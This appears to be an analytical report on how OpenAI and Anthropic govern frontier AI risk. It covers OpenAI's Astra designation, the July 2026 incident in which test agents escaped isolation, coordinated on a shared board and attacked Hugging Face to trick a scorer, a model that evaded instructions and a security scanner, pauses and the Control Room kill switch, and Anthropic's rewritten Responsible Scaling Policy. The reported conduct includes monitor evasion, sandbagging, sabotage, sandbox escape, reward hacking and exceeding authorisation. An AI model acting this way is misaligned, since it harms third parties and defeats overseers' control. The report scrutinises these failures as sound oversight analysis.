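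The same overview discloses that Astra controls its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This increased the risk because OpenAI's monitors depend partly on that text. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI considered this acceptable for now because Astra had mostly evaded monitoring under instruction and broke safety rules less often overall.

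Under the framework, the person who accepted that residual risk had to be Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he had designated. The announcements use "we" throughout rather than naming that person, and they do not give the advisory group's recommendation. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* quotes a vice president, Amelia Glaese, who explained the model's designation to Reuters, but this does not show that she made the decision.

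The framework gave OpenAI a definition to test against, and the company changed its work within a day of concluding that Astra might meet it. The designation also made the product less useful to some paying customers, though it may have had some commercial value, since buyers could take it as a sign that Astra was exceptionally capable. But the framework left OpenAI's managers to decide which safeguards were sufficient. They did so in August, when the model was already built and they had recently seen what a weaker one had done to Hugging Face.

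### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

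Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up too easily. If a user asks an assistant to move a meeting and the calendar rejects the password, a lazy assistant stops. A more persistent one might search the user's files, find a colleague's password and use it without authorisation to move the meeting. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

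The framework has no threshold for failing to stay within scope, because its three tracked areas concern what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. However, it requires safeguards against misbehaviour in any model with Critical cyber abilities, and one safeguard it suggests is that the model reliably follows instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as Astra, the framework could have supplied a reason to stop it. But Jain's statement did not mention the framework, a threshold or a recommendation from the advisory group, and did not identify who made the decision.

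On the public evidence, the decision rested mostly on judgement outside the framework. Jain's "extremely high bar" may be a precise internal standard, but OpenAI has not published it, so a later executive could lower it without breaking any public promise.

The decision still looks like a case of safety changing a launch date. OpenAI held back a finished product with a planned launch month and a measured improvement to sell. It also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers would object to an assistant that exceeded its instructions and then described its work misleadingly. OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its models had accessed two US government websites, so another incident would have been especially damaging. It was also already selling Astra, so a delay harmed it less than it would have harmed a company with nothing else to offer. These reasons do not make the decision less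 sensible, but they make it weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were popular and its rivals were ahead.

### The framework after Astra

In August OpenAI said it needed to go beyond its current framework, and promised to extend it to cover training as well as deployment. It had already added one such rule for Astra and similar models, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it.

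On 28 September, the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make the practice a rule.

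OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages for a model: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra was still among the models OpenAI was holding back. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have still been current in early December, three months after the release of a Critical model. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but only to "potentially" update it, so it may have kept that promise without changing the framework.

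The companion framework from May leaves the same gap. Its highest cyber tier repeats the definition of Critical, and it refers readers who want to know who decides on a release back to the appendix that gives the decision to the chief executive. But it covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI must also present the Safety and Security Committee with any material change and publish its reasons within 30 days.

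The November post is less definite about who checks these decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. This may just be loose drafting, since the new process includes many smaller decisions during research that a senior group could not examine one by one. If so, OpenAI could say which decisions must go to the group and which are optional. Otherwise, whoever runs a project could decide whether the group sees it.

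## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

A rule about releases can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the breach, and each time the work continued or restarted within days.

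Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The report is detailed, but it is the company's own account of its failure and identifies staff only by role. OpenAI also had legal reasons to word it carefully. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

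### From late May to 20 July

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, where agents in separate runs could leave each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whether the team told anyone else or had the power to stop the work.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has not said whom they advised or why, so it is unclear whether a more senior person agreed or their advice was final.

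Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the shared service fail. The next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But responders had known about the board since 27 June, and the other team had known since May. Without that information, the leaders could easily mistake the problem for a fault in one piece of software, which they repaired.

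The repair held for about a day. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Another alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and told the company.

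Shutting down the models themselves took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that they had stopped all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but they found and shut down another version on 29 July.

### Who could have stopped the run

OpenAI has not said who had the authority to stop the run in May or June. Its responders took a service offline on 5 July and stopped the runs on 19 July, so people in the same role probably had that authority on 27 June or could have obtained it quickly. If so, the June failure was one of judgement. In the Columbia case, by contrast, engineers asked for pictures of the wing and a manager had the search stopped.

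Perhaps the team that saw the behaviour in May had less authority to act. Researchers can usually stop their own experiments but not a colleague's, so if the run belonged to someone else, the team could only report it. In August OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests that its staff had not always known who could make those decisions.

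The decision to restart on 7 July may have mattered more than the decision on 27 June. If responders had stopped the run in June, repaired the software and restarted two days later, the agents might still have found another way out, as they did in July. Repairing the software did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI found that the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model it had trained while the first board and the unauthorised internet access existed.

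Leaders who knew about the board would have had reason to ask whether the model was fit to return to testing, as well as whether the software was secure. They might still have decided that it was fit, since they restarted within two days despite already knowing that something had taken administrator control of a service inside a supposedly isolated environment. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy would not have certified a submarine after a repair like this without new evidence and signatures. OpenAI has not said what evidence it required on 7 July or who approved the restart.

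### How much the staff could have known

In its technical report, OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it says "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake.

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. ExploitGym is meant to make agents carry out attacks, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. An alert about scanning inside the network may have looked like a side effect of a test that was working. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the staff had no known precedent. OpenAI has not disclosed how many alerts they handled, but if they saw hundreds of harmless ones a week, this one may not have stood out.

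However, the responders could tell that day that the isolation had failed, because they had found agents in separate runs communicating and moving through the network. OpenAI had relied on isolation to make the test safe to run with fewer safeguards, so there was a strong case for stopping the test, regardless of what the agents seemed likely to do next.

Stopping would also have caused fairly little delay, since staff can run a test again. If each stop delayed testing by half a day and only one alert in 20 were serious, stopping for all 20 would delay testing by ten days. By comparison, OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks after one serious incident.

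Familiarity may have made the warning look less serious, as it did with the Nimrod's fuel leaks. OpenAI says that models cheating on tests is a long-standing problem and that it had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had seen. Staff who deal with cheating every week may come to treat a new instance as another bug to fix. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning, so this is only a possible explanation.

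OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the responders had already received a relevant alert two weeks before the breach, so another alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it differently from that one.

California offers a less forgiving explanation in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The published timeline cannot confirm the claim about culture, because it includes no discussion of a deadline or a product. The messages staff exchanged on 27 June would be much better evidence, if the case produces them.

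### What outsiders have examined

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Their task was to understand how the models behaved, and it largely excluded the staff's decisions.

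About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a shared board, and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. These findings show how widely the agents were cooperating by the time OpenAI noticed, but they do not explain why nobody stopped them earlier.

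Accounts of the investigation's scope differ. Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out all three warnings. The web version of their report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, which covers the June alert and the July outage but not the May warning. The investigators also wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. That assurance is useful for what they studied, but the human decisions needed a separate investigation.

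The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It wants them to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. To explain the advice of 27 June, they would also need the on-call records and interviews with the people working that day. The Columbia investigators used similar evidence to reconstruct the requests for pictures.

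In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations, including METR, would work as "embedded assessors". Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the arrangements fell short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

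One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with an employee who approaches it but is not on an approved list. A responder who disagreed with a decision like the one on 27 June might well be such an employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

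### The model OpenAI did pause

OpenAI's staff did stop another model that year. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes this model, which was designed to work unattended for very long periods. A few staff were using it under monitoring. They told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. In another case it deliberately got around a security scanner.

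OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned its failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When staff recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

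By the standard used in these cases, this policy did bind. No law required the pause, and an OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that it had taken down "a well loved system" and slowed internal progress. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes the remark, but notes that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened. Outsiders learned of the problem, the pause and the repair all at once, from OpenAI itself.

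The dates weaken the argument that nobody could have foreseen the July attack. The GitHub episode must have happened by about mid-May, and OpenAI said it had begun restoring access several weeks before 20 July. Before the alert on 27 June, then, some people at the company had almost certainly seen a persistent model break out of its restrictions and had paused it for that reason. The on-call staff may not have known about this, in which case another warning did not reach the people who needed it.

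The problem with the long-horizon model was probably easier to recognise, because the model had a few known users, had disobeyed a clear instruction and had left the evidence on a public website. In ExploitGym, the agents were supposed to attack things, and the alert went to security responders. An alert that looks like ordinary network noise to a security specialist may worry an alignment researcher who knows what the model did last month. OpenAI had also monitored models' reasoning mainly in its staff's coding work and less in research.

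### Two pauses in training

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models in certain research runs, including those where they could execute code. It said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was on hold.

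These pauses were costly, but they followed a public attack on another company, after which carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend. The September pause is better evidence of whether OpenAI had become more willing to stop. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and sent a question to an outside chatbot. This was much less serious than the July attack, yet OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers during those 11 days.

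Training then resumed with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cited the pause as a safety decision that made it lose ground to competitors, though it did not know whether they applied comparable standards. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time of the pause, so the pause does not show what it would do without that pressure. Still, its response had clearly changed, because it had let cyber tests restart within two days of a more serious compromise in July.

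The September incident also tested the new alert system. The monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts covered this one, they missed the limit by about two hours, but they still took less than half as long as on 19 July.

### A faster way to stop

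In August, OpenAI said it was developing a tool that would let responders halt tests across the company. It announced such a system, called Control Room, on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone has cancelled the job, the software rejects the request.

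Control Room stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Researchers do not have to build a stop button into their own code, which is sensible because that code changes constantly. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. According to The Insider, this last protection already covered research on the most capable models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

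CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to stop the job. Control Room would have made no difference on 27 June, when the on-call staff advised against stopping. In September, it might have helped a great deal if staff had spent most of the two and a half hours shutting things down, but very little if they had spent the time deciding. OpenAI has not said how they spent the time, nor has it published independent tests of the system or figures on how often staff have used it.

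The monitoring model can also trigger a stop itself. This could matter more than the speed, because staff then have to justify restarting the run, whereas in June somebody had to justify stopping it. Automatic stopping will work only if OpenAI tolerates false alarms, because researchers who repeatedly lose a day's work to them will press for a less sensitive monitor.

### Safety cases and reviews before the next stage

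On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. The requirement would move part of the decision to a calmer moment. If somebody has to explain before a run why the isolation will hold, and what evidence would show that it has failed, the on-call staff can compare an alert with that explanation.

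Within six weeks, OpenAI had made the proposal at least partly a rule. When it announced Control Room, it said every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. OpenAI was still writing the framework for full safety cases in September, so the approved documents may be much simpler than those used in aviation. The Nimrod safety case was also approved, so it would help to know who approves OpenAI's safety cases and how many they have rejected.

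OpenAI's post of 18 November describes the checks a model must pass as it moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment can yet prevent harm by itself. It keeps training off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation. OpenAI says it may halt training or withhold a release if the safety evidence falls short.

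Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work. Once the model passes, it can reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, so this review may matter as much as the one before public release.

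The table separates the measures OpenAI says it has introduced from those it had only promised when it described them.

| Measure | Reported as done | Promised or unfinished when described |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run | Control Room works across the research systems and stops output within 35 seconds | Reduce the delay to zero |
| Responding to alerts | Staff are on call day and night and can end an experiment | Shut down a test automatically if nobody answers the page |
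| Safety documents | Research jobs that use agents need an approved safety case | Finish the framework that sets the standard |
| Incident response | OpenAI has begun to add misbehaviour by models to its existing response plan | Define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart work |
| Disclosure | Any employee can propose an incident for publication | Agree objective criteria with other developers and regulators |

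The promises about incident response are the most relevant to what went wrong in May and June. OpenAI's August report lists them under the heading "Changes made", but describes most of them in the future tense. With finished rules, a team that saw agents reach the internet without permission today would know whom to call, and on-call staff could not close the matter alone.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. An employee who thinks the company should publish an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues disagree. A responder who wants to stop a run needs a similar right of appeal, but with an answer within minutes and the run paused until then.

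## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the pause commitment it dropped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy tried to settle some of the company's hardest decisions years ahead. In it, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of its models if the required safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

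### How the pause was meant to work

Under the policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a capability threshold, the company would have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the basic set. ASL-3 was for more capable models, such as one that could help people with ordinary scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. It required filters on users' requests and the model's answers. It also required better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without the filters.

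Suppose tests showed that a new model had reached the biological threshold and the filters needed another three months of work. Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until they were ready, even if a competitor was about to launch. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards such capable models would need. At those levels, it had promised to pause until it met standards that it had mostly not written.

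The contents page of a version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite lists the policy's steps in order. Staff made a preliminary assessment of a model, then a comprehensive one, which led to a decision about its capabilities. They assessed the safeguards in the same way. The company then either carried on or restricted the model's deployment and any further scaling.

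Final decisions rested with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. In 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he judged whether models were safe enough while also helping to lead the research that produced them. The board of directors approved changes to the policy. It had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to appoint some of Anthropic's directors, but the trustees could not veto a change.

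### Where the policy changed what Anthropic did

After a year, Anthropic disclosed that it had not always followed the policy exactly. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, its announcement of the October 2024 version, staff had finished one set of tests three days late, and it was unclear where to record changes to provisional tests. Some tests might also have understated a model's abilities, because staff had not used standard techniques to get the best performance out of it. Anthropic thought these lapses had created very little risk.

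Anthropic reported a three-day delay, which it probably would not have done if it wanted the policy only for show. But it also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had made its teams run tests often instead of improving them. That is plausible, but the longer interval also made the deadline easier to meet.

The same revision made another rule stricter. Staff had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but now they had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, as the Columbia engineers had wanted NASA to do.

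That burden mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had not shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but its models did so well on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewrite, believed Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without such a policy. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to keep them running cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. The written requirement gave people in different departments a reason to put this work ahead of their own priorities. He was still unsure whether the result justified so much effort.

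ASL-3 is therefore good evidence that the policy could redirect staff and money, but weaker evidence that it could stop a launch, because Anthropic described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable and its list of the policy's successes does not include postponing a model.

Anthropic had also narrowed the security requirement shortly before it took effect. From 14 May 2025, ASL-3 no longer required protecting the model weights from theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled engineer with unusual access. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a trick that got past the filters than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights.

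The argument may be correct, but it would have been just as correct a year earlier, and Anthropic adopted it when the standard was about to take effect. Lehman's history of raising its limits when it reached them is a good reason to be suspicious of that timing, though the timing does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In the new version, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did from recommendations it would follow only if others did too.

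| Danger | What Anthropic promises to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new and far more destructive weapons of these kinds | Extend ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security that can resist states |
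| Sabotage by an AI system that a company relies on heavily | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI that automates the work of large research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states, malicious insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

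Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. What it recommends and what it promises differ much more for automated research. It recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on using the company's models, but it promises mainly to do research, keep records, run tests and publish reports.

The rewrite removed requirements that Anthropic had yet to meet, though, as Williams and Freund point out, it did not lower any safeguard already in use. Anthropic moved security against theft by states from the commitments to the recommendations. It also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which a model would have reached when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. For such a model, Anthropic would have had to set out an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable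 level.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safety.

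Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor. If Anthropic and two rivals were within a few months of one another and only one of the rivals had good safeguards, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. This is probably the most dangerous of the likely situations, and also the one in which Anthropic would achieve least by stopping alone.

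The old policy also had an exception for that situation, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

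The two policies differ most when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards, or pause, unless it could show that a rival lacked them. Under the new policy, it can proceed unless it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies reveal little about their unreleased models, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence.

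### Reports, goals and outside reviewers

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report has to give the overall risk and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. Unlike a system card, which usually describes one new model, a Risk Report is meant to show the combined risk from the company's models, taking its safeguards into account.

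The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what happens to the models. The board and the trust must also approve if an important part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This lets people further from the daily business veto decisions that rely on the argument competition makes most tempting. But the officer also interprets the policy, so may have to judge when that argument is important enough to require approval from the board and the trust.

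Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 it must also obtain one whenever the trust asks. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it sees almost everything removed from the public version. It publishes its opinion, including any disagreement, although a review that the trust requests may stay private. Anthropic asks for the opinion within 30 days but can act before receiving it, and the reviewers have no power to stop a model.

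The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding. One goal was to get past its own filters more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders who compete for rewards by attacking them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had only "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the results of an automated attack system with those of competitions held between April and September.

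An unenforced goal can therefore still lead to completed work, at least when the work is an interesting research problem that does not delay a product. Anthropic set this goal and judged for itself that it had met it. A goal that required the company to postpone a profitable model would be a much better test of whether publicity can replace a commitment.

### The argument over stopping alone

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan argued that stopping alone would not help anyone. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

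Karnofsky added that the commitment had distorted the work. People understood the higher levels to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach those levels within about two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without a pause that might last for years. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, because finding that it had could halt the company.

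This is a serious objection to any threshold that triggers a very disruptive response. The project team that graded the Nimrod's fire risk "Tolerable" faced a similar temptation, since a worse grade would have created work it could not easily take on. But a company can also address this by giving the measurement to someone who would not bear the losses from a pause. Anthropic instead dropped the pause commitment and left its executives in charge of the measurement.

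Karnofsky thought a pause could be right in some circumstances, but that nobody could reliably describe them in advance, because so much would depend on the politics of the day and the strength of the evidence. He expected that a lone pause in 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He may well be right about that. But deciding later leaves the decision to executives with a finished model, waiting customers and a rival close behind, which is when an earlier promise would be most useful.

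Critics objected more to the timing of the argument than to the argument itself. Some people in AI safety recalled Anthropic employees telling them, often and explicitly, that the policy bound the company in advance and that outsiders should hold it to that. They said people had chosen jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also said a voluntary pause had never been a central aim of such policies, although he wished the original had not so strongly suggested that Anthropic was promising to stop even if others did not.

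The critics have a good case based on the policy's wording. Readers would reasonably take the opening sentence of version 2.2 as a promise to stop, and the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

Their overall verdict was more favourable. They disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think it was better to admit the limits of a commitment than to keep one that Anthropic would not honour. They valued the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained in such a structured way why it was going ahead. But they feared that competitors would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and wrote that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework".

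They said they were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, dropping the commitment in February 2026 removed little protection, but it did remove a possible warning. Governments find it much harder to ignore a company that stops work at great cost than one that publicly reports that its own risks are unacceptable and then launches the model anyway.

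### A rule that its author can rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy eight times in less than three years. The table sorts the most important changes by direction, using the policy texts and the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Stricter or more open | Looser or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Staff must argue that a model is far enough below a threshold | Six months between full assessments, not three; a model that can copy itself and survive unaided triggers further tests, not stricter safeguards |
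| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level before it reaches the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security excludes all sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports, the Roadmap and some outside review | No general commitment to pause |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Anthropic states that it may still pause in cases the policy does not list | The people who criticise a draft Risk Report need not be separate from its authors |
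| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | The threshold for new weapons covers disasters as bad as COVID-19, not only far worse ones | The model must be able to replace a rare specialist, not just help significantly |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, not everyone with regular clearance |

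The trust gained real powers in April 2026, and some of the looser rules were probably better than the ones they replaced, so these revisions were not a steady retreat. A policy written in 2023 for chatbots would have been a poor guide to AI systems that write and run their own code. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed every kind of change, and the board approved it. Anthropic could publish the new text on the day it took effect, so employees, customers and governments had no guaranteed time to object.

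The wording of a threshold can determine whether a model crosses it, as the threshold for automated research shows. Under version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

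Anthropic measures the pace of progress by "effective" scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years of growth in one, or 9 x 9 = 81 times. But suppose other sources of progress are running out, so that growth would slow to threefold without AI's help, and AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with growth without it, since 3 x 3 = 9, but growth is no faster than before, so this part of the threshold has not been crossed.

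Anthropic chose this result deliberately because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend is some reason to expect the trend to continue. But a company in that position would already depend on AI for half of its progress, which is surely worth an outside review. Under the July wording, that review would be compulsory only if the models could also replace the human researchers or if the trust asked for it.

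A company can bind its staff with a document that it may rewrite. An engineer who wanted to launch Claude Opus 4 without filters could not change the policy, and would have had to persuade executives who had publicly endorsed it. The document can also bind the executives for a while, because changing it in public is embarrassing and may damage their employees' trust in them. That pressure was enough for ASL-3, which was manageable, but not for a standard that might have stopped development for years, because complying would have hurt the company much more than the embarrassment of a rewrite.

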